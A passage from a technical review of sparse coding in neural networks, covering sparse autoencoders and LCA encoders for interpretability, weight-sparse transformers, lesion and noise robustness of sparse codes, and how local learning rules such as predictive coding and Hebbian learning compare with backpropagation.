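The language model is identical in all three cases, but the descriptions differ in completeness and sparsity. After O'Neill and colleagues set very small values to zero, the LCA used about half as many active units as the SAE, but it had a larger error. They also say they didn't optimise the LCA for an experiment of this size, so its tie with the SAE isn't good evidence that iteration doesn't help.

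The description score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a judge that ignored the description and always answered "active" would score 0.67. The test used at least five examples of each kind, so a median of 0.6 suggests that many descriptions of SAE and LCA units were little help. The encoder with a hidden layer also works in one pass and learns by backpropagation, but it scored much better, so a more flexible encoder can produce units that are easier to describe without iterating.

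The gap should matter most when atoms overlap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that one-pass SAEs favour dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, even if the true features are correlated. It proposes MP-SAE, whose encoder uses matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes this as choosing active units one after another instead of all at once.

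In the two-atom example, a single pass activated both atoms for the input (1, 0.1). Matching pursuit instead chooses d₁ first and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.1). The match with d₂ then drops from 0.68 to 0.08, so d₂ no longer looks important. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, this sequential encoder works well even when features are highly correlated.

Better encoders can't remove every distortion, and fixing absorption and splitting requires a different objective. Dorrell's results apply to an encoder with no amortisation gap, so both problems would still occur if an LCA found the best possible code for every token.

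### Language models trained to be sparse

Building sparsity into the model avoids the reconstruction problem, because the sparse parts are the ones the model actually uses. Barez and colleagues list methods that make a model's features, weights or attention sparse during training. These methods all change the model, so any gain in interpretability has to be weighed against a possible loss in performance.

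*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the closest comparison at equal performance. Its models are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The study measures interpretability by removing everything a model doesn't need for a particular task and counting the connections in the part that remains, called a circuit.

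On simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. The sparse models' circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing only their few units severely reduced performance.

Matching the models on loss is the right choice, since a weak model might have small circuits simply because it does less. But a sparse model has to make up for its missing weights in some other way, such as by having more units, so a dense model with the same resources would probably predict text better. The result means that researchers can get simpler circuits at the same loss if they use more resources.

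Smaller circuits also follow partly from the sparsity itself. In a dense model, 10 units in one layer have 100 connections to 10 units in the next. If each unit keeps only one connection in ten, about 10 remain, and the circuit is ten times smaller even if its units are no easier to understand. Fewer connections make the circuit easier to trace, but they don't show that a person could predict what the units do. As with sparse PCA, the sparsity is primarily in the weights, although the study found that activations also became sparser as more weights were set to zero.

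*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights can be explained individually in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Its dense comparisons include Pythia-70M and the dense model from a sparse-and-dense pair named after SimpleStories. The pair is the better control because Pythia-70M differs from the sparse models in more than sparsity. Counting only nonzero weights is also fairer than counting all weights, because a sparse model has many zero weights, which need no explanation.

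These sparse models are less capable than ordinary language models, so they can't yet replace them. One way to use them is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, or bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and test whether the dense model behaves the same way. However, this would bring back the difficulty with SAEs, because the explanation of the dense model would be only as good as the match between the two models.

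## Do sparse codes fail more gradually when units or weights are lost?

No published experiment seems to have compared how accuracy falls with damage in a sparse coding classifier and an ordinary network of equal clean accuracy. In theory, a sparse code may be fragile because each decision depends on few units, or resilient because an iterative encoder can find a new code using the units that remain. Existing experiments test parts of each argument, mostly in networks that differ from both kinds of classifier.

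The damage here is to the network itself, such as a fault in a chip, while the input stays intact.

### How to damage a network and measure the result

The simplest test sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero and measures accuracy on the usual test images. Other tests add a random number to every weight or round every weight to one of a few levels. In each case, the experimenter increases the damage in steps, repeats each step with several random draws, and plots accuracy against damage.

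The order of deletion also matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) deleted units in three ways: at random, in decreasing order of the size of their outgoing weights, and greedily, removing at each step the unit whose removal lowers accuracy most. For the first two, they report the area under the accuracy curve as the share of deleted units rises from 0 to 80%, scaled so that perfect accuracy throughout would give 1. For greedy deletion, they measure the point of collapse by counting the units removed before accuracy falls below 50%.

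The area under the accuracy curve can't show on its own whether a network fails gradually. Suppose a ten-class classifier's accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% to 10% as the share of deleted units rises from 0 to 80%. Another classifier stays at 95% until it has lost 40% of its units, then drops immediately to 10%. Both have an area of 0.525, but only the first degrades gracefully. They can be distinguished by two collapse points, the deleted shares at which accuracy falls below 90% and below 50%. These are 5% and 42% for the first classifier, and both are 40% for the second.

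### A simple model of unit loss

As an illustration, suppose that k active units contribute equally to a decision and that damage removes each one independently with probability p. On average, k(1 − p) units remain, with a standard deviation of √(kp(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread of the remaining evidence:

√(p/((1 − p)k))

At p = 0.2, both codes keep 80% of their evidence on average. The spread is 16% for k = 10 and 3.5% for k = 200, so some images lose much more than others under the sparser code.

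That doesn't mean the sparser code fails more suddenly. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong when less than half of its original evidence remains. The share of images it gets wrong is then:

| Units lost | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 active units | 0.6% | 17% | 38% | 63% | 97% |
| 200 active units | 0% | 0.2% | 47% | 99.8% | 100% |

With 10 active units, errors start earlier but increase gradually. With 200, almost no errors occur until close to half of the units are gone, and then nearly every image fails. The sparser code tolerates moderate damage less well but fails more gradually. Real images differ in how much evidence they can lose, which would make the failure with 200 active units less abrupt.

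Units rarely contribute equally. If their contributions are a₁, a₂ and so on, the same calculation holds with k replaced by an effective number of units, (Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ². Five units contributing 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as 64/20 = 3.2 equal units. Sager and colleagues prove a similar result for an additive model, where random deletion causes less relative fluctuation as the effective number rises.

In this model, the spread depends on the number of active units, not their share of the dictionary. The code for Seung's first MNIST digit had 122 active atoms out of 784. If they contributed equally, losing 20% of the units would give a spread of only 4.5%. A sparse code from a large dictionary can therefore be fairly stable when units are lost.

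The model also leaves out the evidence for competing answers. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) analyse how reliably a unit can recognise a pattern from its active elements. In one simulation, a pattern had 24 active elements and any input sharing at least 12 of them counted as a match, so the pattern could lose half its elements and still be recognisable. At p = 0.2, it would lose more than half only about once in 4,600 cases. A threshold this low would cause many false matches in a small or dense code, but with sparse random patterns, false matches become exponentially rarer as the total number of units grows. Learned codes are less favourable than random ones because similar images share many active units.

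### Running the encoder again after damage

An iterative encoder can respond to the loss of a unit without further training. In the two-atom example, the input (1, 0.1) has the code (0.7, 0) because the first unit inhibits the second. If the first unit fails, the inhibition disappears and the second unit's output rises to 0.38, which makes up for part of the loss. The squared length of the residual rises from 0.10 to 0.64, but it would rise to 1.01 if the second unit's output stayed at 0.

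But a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct label. In the earlier example, if the larger output decides between classes A and B, the intact network chooses A, the frozen code gives a tie, and the recomputed code chooses B because compensation adds evidence for the wrong class. Recomputing helps classification when the atoms that take over favour the same class as the lost one, or when the classifier pools overlapping atoms. If the classifier summed the two outputs in the example, the total would fall from 0.7 to 0.38 with the recomputed code and to zero with the frozen one.

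A one-pass encoder with the same atoms and threshold gives the second unit an output of 0.38 before and after the first unit is lost. In this example, the iterative encoder produces the same output after the loss. Its advantage has to come from larger dictionaries, where several atoms can adjust together to compensate for the lost unit.

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, tested the loss of units in a sparse coding model of the visual cortex. The model represented image patches of 12 × 12 pixels with 288 units, twice the number of pixels, whose outputs could not be negative. They silenced every unit that preferred vertical or near-vertical orientations. When the other units' outputs were frozen, the image deteriorated badly, especially along vertical edges. When the remaining units could settle on a new optimal code, the model recovered the image.

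No single unit replaced a lost one. Barrett and colleagues found no two atoms in the model that pointed in similar directions, so compensation required small changes in many units, including some that had previously contributed little or nothing. In a milder test, they removed half of the units that preferred one direction of movement. Most test patterns needed no compensation, but it substantially reduced the error for a few, mainly those with edges at the affected orientation.

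Compensation works only up to the recovery boundary, beyond which no combination of the remaining units can represent the input. A smaller network of 32 units tracking two signals withstood the loss of a selected 25% of its units, but failed partly at 50%, when every unit that could represent negative values of one signal was gone. With random deletion, it tolerated losses of 70–80%. Capping each unit's firing rate at 80 spikes per second reduced this to 40–50%, because the remaining units could no longer increase their output enough. A network of four units had no redundancy and reached the boundary after losing one.

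These results show that recomputing can rescue a reconstruction. They don't show that it rescues a classifier, and the study has no network trained by backpropagation for comparison. The following procedure would test classification directly:

1. Encode the test images with the intact network, set the outputs of the lost units to zero, and classify the frozen codes.
2. Remove the lost atoms from the dictionary, encode the images again, and use the same classifier on the new codes.
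3. Train a new classifier on the recomputed codes.

If accuracy is higher in step 2 than in step 1, competition between units compensates for the damage. If accuracy is high only in step 3, the layer still carries the information but the original classifier can't use it. For a one-pass layer, steps 1 and 2 give the same result because the units don't affect each other.

Competition can also spread a fault. Suppose the first unit's output sticks at 0.7 and the input is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the second atom. The second unit should output 0.7, but inhibition from the faulty unit lowers this to 0.28. The fault would not affect the second unit in a one-pass layer. A test that only sets outputs to zero would not detect this problem.

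### Noisy and rounded weights

Weight noise alters the weights of a sparse code's active atoms and, if the noise is large enough, activates the wrong atoms. Sulam and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small change to the whole dictionary leaves the inactive atoms inactive if the encoder gap is large enough.

In the two-atom example, the gap is 0.04 for the input (1, 0.1), and the residual has length 0.316. Changing the second atom by a vector of length δ changes its dot product with the residual by at most 0.316δ, so the atom stays inactive if δ is below 0.04/0.316, or about 0.126. Rounding each of its two entries to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1 changes the atom by at most 0.094, too little to activate it. With eight levels, the change can reach 0.20, which could activate it. Larger dictionaries usually have some atoms much closer to the threshold, so they need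 more levels.

If an error changes the code at one step of an iterative encoder, later steps can correct it, because the algorithm still converges to the minimum of the same objective. But an error in a stored weight affects every step and moves the minimum. If an LCA circuit stores its inhibitory weights separately from its atoms, noise can also make the two inconsistent.

These questions matter in practice for neuromorphic chips, whose electronic units communicate through brief pulses called spikes. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, Kasenbacher (2026) runs the algorithm on one such chip and compares the chip with a conventional graphics processor. The stated aims are to show that this is feasible and to find where it is worthwhile, not to measure fault tolerance.

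*Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) measures the effect of deleting neurons from a spiking network that solves large systems of linear equations. The error didn't change until the number of deleted neurons passed a threshold, and using more neurons for each unknown raised that threshold. The illustration with 200 active units shows the same pattern of high tolerance followed by a clear breaking point. The network doesn't classify images or compute sparse codes, so the result is only indirect evidence about an LCA.

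### Lesion experiments on classifiers

*Locally Connected Spiking Neural Networks for Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2019) comes closest to a matched comparison involving sparse activity. Saunders, Patel and colleagues damaged two spiking networks that both classified about 93.5% of MNIST digits correctly. Both learned without labels, using a local rule based on the relative timing of spikes. In the sparser network, all 900 output neurons competed, and usually one won. The other network divided the image into 16 overlapping regions with 250 neurons each, and one neuron could win in each region.

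The network with 16 regions was still nearly 90% accurate after losing half its connections, and nearly 60% accurate after losing 90% of them. After losing 90% of its neurons, it still classified just under 80% of digits correctly. The sparser network's accuracy fell faster in both tests. This agrees with the illustration, but the sparser network also started with far fewer neurons, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. After 90% of neurons were deleted, it had about 90 left, while the 16-region network had 400.

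They also trained a network from the start with 25 neurons per region, about as many as survived the deletion. It reached 84%, compared with 80% for the damaged network, although its regions had a different size and spacing. Most of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to the network's small size. The surviving neurons continued to compete after the damage, so the experiment tested only recomputed codes. It included no network trained by backpropagation.

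Sager and colleagues provide the closest lesion study across learning rules. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learned to add numbers modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. One network used ordinary backpropagation. For the other, they rescaled the gradients so that every unit in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. They then deleted units from that layer:

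| | Ordinary backpropagation | Equalised learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before damage | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Effective number of units | 154 | 254 |
| Area under curve, random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Area under curve, largest outgoing weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Units lost before accuracy falls below 50%, greedy deletion | 23 | 61 |
| Share removable with accuracy above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |

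The two networks weren't exactly equal in accuracy, but the ordinary network was the more accurate one, so the gap can't explain the other network's greater tolerance. Spreading the computation over more units helped most when the deletion targeted important ones. The last row shows the opposite effect, because the ordinary network had many nearly unused units that could be removed with little effect. How fragile a network seems can therefore depend on which units the experimenter removes.

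The effective number here is calculated from the sizes of the outgoing weights, not from how many units are active for one input. A sparse code can use all its atoms equally often even if only ten are active at a time. Making the outgoing weights nearly equal in size, without changing the gradients, gave the same tolerance of random deletion, so how widely the computation is spread seems to matter more than the rule that produced it.

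Two other studies can be mistaken for lesion tests. In one, Ahmad and Scheinkman compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks that keep only the most active units in each layer, training both by backpropagation. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.31% for the best ordinary network and 99.09% for the best sparse one. Across 11 noise levels, including zero noise, accuracy averaged 88% for the ordinary network and 94% for the sparse one. The sparse network was more robust to noise at nearly equal clean accuracy, but the noise was in the images, and no units or weights were removed.

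Ladret, Casanova and Perrinet (2023), in *Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations*, removed small weights from the sparse codes of CIFAR-10 images. With their best learned dictionary, accuracy was 79.20% before removal and 79.26% after the heaviest removal. With a fixed dictionary of varied filters, accuracy fell from 75.08% to 65.20%. They trained a new classifier at each level of removal and removed only the smallest weights, so the experiment measures how much of the code a classifier needs rather than how an existing classifier responds to damage.

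### Dropout and repair

Dropout during training can determine the result of a lesion comparison. Training with 20% dropout switches off a random fifth of the units at each step, which is almost the same damage as a lesion test with p = 0.2. A network trained this way may tolerate lesions because of the dropout, regardless of its representation. In Paiton and colleagues' best-matched MNIST pair, only the network without an LCA used dropout in its first layer, so a lesion test would favour that network.

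Removing dropout from the ordinary network would avoid this problem, but the baseline would then be weaker than the one many people would use. A fair study should test the ordinary network both with and without dropout. It could also delete random atoms while training the sparse coding classifier's readout. Dropout affects more than tolerance to lost units. Sager and colleagues found that it spread the computation over more units but also increased the size of the weights and the margin between the correct answer and its nearest rival.

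Recomputing a sparse code is a form of repair, so the ordinary network should get a simple repair too. One option is to divide the surviving outputs by 1 − p, which restores their expected total but leaves the relative spread unchanged. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses a related method, strengthening the surviving connections to compensate for those it removes. The method worked best when no connection grew by more than a factor of about three to six. If an LCA classifier outperforms an ordinary network only when the ordinary network gets no repair, the advantage may come from the repair rather than from sparse coding.

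## Is the learning rule responsible, or the encoder?

An LCA classifier differs from an ordinary network in both its encoder and its dictionary, so finding the cause of a difference in robustness requires testing intermediate networks with only one of the two changed.

### Crossing dictionaries with encoders

A crossed design includes every combination of dictionary and encoder. Three kinds of dictionary and two kinds of encoder make six classifiers, and studies described earlier come close to each of them:

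| Dictionary | One-pass encoder | Iterative encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | Seung's random network | Ladret and colleagues' fixed filters |
| Learned by reconstruction | Paiton and colleagues' linear units with an LCA's weights | LCA classifier |
| Learned from labels by backpropagation | ResNet-18 | SDNet-18 |

Comparing two classifiers in the same row shows the effect of the encoder, and comparing classifiers in the same column shows the effect of the dictionary. In a proper experiment, all six would have the same number of atoms, kind of readout, average number of active units and accuracy.

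The encoders need different thresholds to have the same number of active units. In the two-atom example, with the input (1, 0.1) and a threshold of 0.3, the iterative encoder activates one unit and the one-pass encoder activates two. Raising the one-pass threshold to 0.7 turns off the second unit but also lowers the first unit's output from 0.7 to 0.3. Equally sparse codes can therefore differ in how informative they are, which is another reason to match accuracy as well.

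The unlearned dictionary also needs a precise definition. Its atoms could be independent random numbers, which contain no information about images, or patches cut at random from training images, which contain a lot even though no algorithm has fitted them. An experiment that used only patches could make learning look unnecessary when much of the result came from information in the training images.

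Suppose the six classifiers have matched accuracy on clean images and these accuracies under noise (the numbers are invented):

| Dictionary | One-pass encoder | Iterative encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | 40% | 46% |
| Learned by reconstruction | 42% | 52% |
| Learned from labels | 45% | 51% |

The usual comparison is between the LCA classifier, at 52% accuracy, and the ordinary network, at 45%. Changing the ordinary network's encoder first adds 6 points, and then changing its dictionary adds 1. Changing the dictionary first lowers accuracy by 3 points, and then changing the encoder adds 10. The total gain is 7 points either way, but how much each change contributes depends on the order, because the iterative encoder helps more with a reconstruction dictionary than with the others. A study should therefore report all six accuracies, not just an average effect for each factor.

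The design still doesn't isolate the learning rule, because a dictionary learned from labels also has a different objective from one learned by reconstruction. The obvious addition is a dictionary that learns reconstruction by backpropagation through the encoder. With a one-pass encoder, this is a sparse autoencoder. If the encoder is iterative and has converged, backpropagation makes the same updates as ordinary dictionary learning, so an experiment would have no difference between learning rules to measure.

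### What existing comparisons suggest

Some direct evidence favours the encoder. In *Exploring the Potential of Sparse Coding for Machine Learning*, Lundquist (2020) studied convolutional sparse coding in image classifiers and attributed its contribution to accuracy to the nonlinear encoding rather than the learned dictionary. Lundquist also found that sparse coding made classifiers trained on clean images more robust to adversarial perturbations and high-frequency noise. However, Lundquist's attribution to the encoding concerns accuracy, and the robustness could have a different cause.

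The best evidence on robustness to noise comes from comparing SDNet-18 with ResNet-18, whose average accuracies under Gaussian noise differ by about 6 points. Both learned from labels by backpropagation, so the gap comes from the encoder. Their atoms still differ because training through different encoders produces different weights, whereas Paiton and colleagues' selectivity experiment used identical atoms.

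The dictionary also affects accuracy. Ladret and colleagues' best learned dictionary gave about 4 points higher accuracy than their fixed filters, and the gap grew to 14 points after they removed the smallest weights from the codes. A learned dictionary may therefore matter most when a code has to be very sparse.

In an LCA, the atoms also determine what activates each unit, but sparse autoencoders for language models have separate encoder weights, so the two can be studied separately. Korznikov and colleagues' random controls suggest that the encoder weights may contribute more than the atoms to how interpretable the units look. This agrees with Lundquist's emphasis on encoding, but all of the encoders worked in one pass, so the controls didn't test the effect of iteration.

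### Training a dictionary through an iterative encoder

SDNet-18 shows that backpropagation can train a dictionary with an iterative encoder. The two-atom example shows how a dictionary trained this way learns something quite different from reconstruction.

Let g be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the active weights of the code. Differentiating the exact formula for those weights gives the gradient for an active atom dₖ:

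βₖ(x − Dr) − rₖD₊β, where β = (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹g

The first term contains the residual, as the usual dictionary update does, but multiplies it by an error signal βₖ instead of the activity rₖ. The second term appears because changing one atom changes how much of the input the others have to reconstruct. Inactive atoms have zero gradient, as in ordinary dictionary learning.

The input (1, 0.5) has the code (0.4375, 0.4375), so a classifier that compares the two outputs gives classes A and B a probability of 0.5 each. If the correct class is B, the errors at the two units are 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹ gives 1.25 and −1.25. Inhibition enlarges the error signal and the score gap by the same factor of 2.5.

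The residual is (0.3, 0.15). With a step size of 1, the two rules change the atoms as follows:

| | Change in d₁ | Change in d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (0.131, 0.066) | (0.131, 0.066) |
| Classification loss | (−0.156, −0.625) | (0.594, −0.25) |

The reconstruction update moves both atoms towards the input by the same amount, and the classifier still can't distinguish A from B. The label-based update nearly aligns d₂ with the input and turns d₁ away from it. Once the atoms are rescaled to length 1, the code for the same input is (0, 0.82), so the classifier correctly predicts B.

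This makes d₁ a worse description of the image but a better feature for the classifier. A dictionary trained this way may lose some of the properties people expect of sparse codes, such as atoms that look like parts of images.

Overlapping atoms also make such training less stable. When two active units have equal and opposite errors, the enlargement factor is 1/(1 − d₁·d₂), where d₁·d₂ is the overlap between their atoms. The factor is 2.5 for an overlap of 0.6 but 100 for an overlap of 0.99. SDNet-18 limits this effect by stopping the encoder after two iterations.

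### When predictive coding becomes backpropagation

A local learning rule can make the same weight changes as backpropagation, even though people often contrast the two. Predictive coding is the clearest example.

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, describes how the strict version learns from a labelled example:

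1. Fix the first layer at the input and the last layer at the correct output.
2. Adjust the activities in between to reduce the sum of squared prediction errors.
3. Change each layer's weights in the direction that reduces the errors that remain.

Suppose a chain of three linear units has an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2. The hidden activity is 1 and the output is 2, but the correct output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, backpropagation gives a gradient of 1 for the second weight. For the first weight, it sends the output error of 1 back through the weight of 2, which gives a gradient of 2.

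Strict predictive coding first sets the hidden activity h to 0.6, the value that minimises ½(h − 1)² + ½(2h − 1)². The prediction errors are then 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Multiplying each error by the activity that feeds into its unit gives gradients of 0.4 for the first weight and 0.12 for the second. Their ratio is 3.3 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 under backpropagation, so a larger step size wouldn't make the two rules agree.

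The gradients differ because the hidden activity has moved. One remedy is the fixed prediction assumption, which holds every prediction at its value from the original forward pass while the errors settle. The hidden error in the example then settles at 2, and the gradients are 2 and 1, the same as with backpropagation. Rosenbaum proves that this version gives exact gradients in any feedforward network if the activities are adjusted with a step size of 1 for at least as many iterations as there are layers.

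Several local rules approximate backpropagation under a more general condition. In *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) consider networks that minimise an internal energy plus the classification loss multiplied by a coefficient, here γ. Before the label has any influence, the activities settle where the gradient of the internal energy is zero. Only the classification loss can then move them from that point, so when the label is introduced they start to move exactly along the gradient of that loss. If they don't move far, the resulting weight changes are close to those of backpropagation.

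In the example, this means multiplying the output's squared error by γ. Dividing the resulting gradients by γ makes them comparable:

| γ | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 1.92 | 0.94 |
| Backpropagation | 2 | 1 |

Millidge and colleagues show that the same condition explains why two other local methods, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning, can approximate backpropagation. Both compare the network's activity with and without the label's influence.

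Sparse coding fits this description too. Its cost E is an internal energy, and the encoder's loop lets the activities settle. Suppose E also includes a label term with a very small weight γ. If the same atoms stay active, subtracting the ordinary dictionary update from the update with the label term and dividing by γ gives the negative of the label gradient derived above. Local updates could therefore train a dictionary on labels. Ordinary dictionary learning differs from backpropagation on labels mainly because it has no label term, not because its updates are local.

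Given these results, a study that uses fixed predictions and a step size of 1 is comparing backpropagation with itself, apart from rounding errors. Strict predictive coding can differ more from backpropagation. Rosenbaum trained a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST and found that the two methods reached similar accuracy with different weight updates. With small step sizes and more than 100 iterations, the updates from strict predictive coding came close to the true gradients in the last two layers but not in the first two. Any effect on the representation should therefore be easiest to find in the early layers. However, strict predictive coding failed to train a larger network on CIFAR-10, where a robustness comparison would be more informative.

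### Hebbian learning and robustness

Hebbian rules strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. They differ more from backpropagation, because the hidden layers usually learn without labels. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, change the weight from input i to hidden unit j by

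Δwᵢⱼ = η zⱼ(xᵢ − Σₖ zₖwᵢₖ)

Here z is the hidden activity, so the sum is a reconstruction of the input. The rule is therefore the dictionary update (residual times activity), with the activities computed in a single pass. In the crossed design, this network belongs in the cell that combines a reconstruction dictionary with a one-pass encoder. The earlier evidence for that cell covered only selectivity.

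On MNIST, Inoue and colleagues compared networks with 2,000 hidden units and no negative weights. The Hebbian network, with an output layer trained by backpropagation, classified 94.20% of test images correctly, compared with 94.47% for the network trained entirely by backpropagation. With 10,000 test images, these accuracies would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point, regardless of how much the two networks' errors overlapped.

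They then ran two gradient-based attacks on networks with non-negative weights, one with a single step and one using projected gradient descent with 40 steps. The Hebbian network's accuracy stayed stable under the 40-step attack until the limit on each pixel's change reached 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell steadily. The backpropagation network's accuracy dropped sharply under both attacks.

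This is promising for reconstruction without an iterative encoder, but the networks may be less closely matched than they look. Inoue and colleagues don't specify the output layer of the Hebbian network they attacked. Their fully local version, which also trains the output layer without backpropagation, reached 90.77%, 3.7 points below backpropagation. The ban on negative weights also lowers the baseline's accuracy, which was 98.26% without it. An unrestricted network may be either more robust or less robust than the restricted one.

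A different Hebbian rule, by Krotov and Hopfield, is a useful control. Under the same restriction and with an output layer trained by backpropagation, it reached 97.98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell gradually under the single-step attack but sharply under the 40-step attack. Local learning is therefore not enough to make a network robust, although testing with only a weak attack can make it seem to be.

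Sparse weights don't explain the difference either, since about 90% of the weights were zero in both the Hebbian and the backpropagation network. Inoue and colleagues instead explain it by what the hidden units learned. The Hebbian units represent central strokes that many versions of a digit share, while backpropagation strengthens connections at the borders of digits, where classes differ more. If so, the cause is probably the learning objective rather than the locality of the Hebbian rule.

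### Other local rules and what they change

Training one layer at a time also avoids sending errors through the whole network. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained three hidden layers of 1,000 units, freezing each before starting the next. Each layer's loss combines the classification loss of a random, frozen readout with a term that keeps the ratio of distances between classes to distances within classes close to a chosen value, slightly above 1.

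Ren and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of backpropagation on MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Under a single-step attack and under Gaussian noise, their networks lost accuracy more slowly, and deeper layers were more robust than shallower ones. The noise results are more convincing, because Inoue and colleagues' experiment showed that single-step attacks can be misleading. But the new loss controls distances between images, which could produce robustness with any learning rule. Training the same network end to end on the sum of the layer losses would separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rule.

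A similar problem appears in a later study of the Hebbian rule, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026). The inputs were fixed features from pretrained networks for video and sound, so only the later layers differed. The study measured how much information about the input a hidden layer retained for a given amount of information about the class.

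In the main comparisons, Hebbian networks retained less information than equally sparse backpropagation networks, with slightly lower accuracy on some datasets. However, shallow backpropagation networks without negative weights retained a similar amount to the Hebbian networks. Excluding negative weights may therefore account for much of the compression that the Hebbian rule appears to produce. Retaining less information might help robustness, but the measure doesn't test robustness.

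Purely local learning still reduces accuracy on harder images. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, using labels only for a linear readout. The network combines fixed colour and orientation filters with inhibition and several local learning rules, one of which again multiplies a residual by an activity.

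| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Fixed filters, no learning except the readout | 61.4% |
| Hebbian learning only | 71.0% |
| All local rules | 80.1% |
| Same network, with gradients from the labels allowed in | 83.4% |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 85.8% |

The convolutional network, which had about as many parameters as the local network, led it by 5.7 points. Letting label gradients also change the local network's internal weights reduced that lead by 3.3 points, so the remaining 2.4 points probably come from the architecture. The architecture contributes even more to the local network's own accuracy. Guessing gives 10%, and the fixed filters supply 51 of the 70 points that the local network gains over guessing. Removing the rule that makes units less correlated lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing any other component. This suggests that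 some form of competition between units is important even without an iterative encoder.

Different learning rules leave detectable traces in a trained network. In Inoue and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the distribution of weight sizes had two peaks with Krotov and Hopfield's rule but not with backpropagation or the other Hebbian rule. Ren and colleagues found that the variance of hidden activity was spread differently over its main directions after layerwise training than after backpropagation. But these traces need not affect robustness, and they reflect the objectives as well as the rules.

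### Comparing learning rules with the human brain

Leutenegger trained the same convolutional architecture with four learning rules, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Besides backpropagation and predictive coding, the study included feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a connection according to the order in which the two units it joins fire. An untrained network served as a control.

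For every pair among 720 images, the study measured how differently each network responded to the two images. It did the same with brain scans of three people, then correlated the networks' rankings of the pairs with those from the scans. LOC is a visual region that comes after V1 and is involved in recognising objects.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Correlation with V1 | Correlation with LOC |
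|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |

In LOC, the differences between the four trained networks were not significant. The untrained network's lead in the V1 column is weak evidence that training makes a network less like the brain. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, traced that lead to a pattern of brain activity common to all the images. Removing the pattern reduced the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When Leutenegger instead fitted a regression to predict brain activity from each network's features, the backpropagation network did better than the untrained one. It also did better for all eight people in a second dataset.

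The follow-up also found that the brightness and contrast of an image predicted V1 activity better than any of the networks did. So even a correct ranking of the networks might reflect how they respond to brightness rather than what they have learned about shapes.

The table is weak evidence about networks at equal accuracy, because the trained networks' accuracies are so far apart. The brain data were too noisy to reveal small differences, so the lack of significant differences in LOC isn't evidence of equivalence.

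### Identical outputs, different internals

Two networks with equal accuracy can still make different errors. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that match much more closely, giving practically the same output for every input.

Each network that Kumar and colleagues studied generates an image by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. The reference networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents for the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted a network that generates a skull into ordinary layers. They then trained a copy of that architecture from new random weights to reproduce the image, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with gradients from backpropagation.

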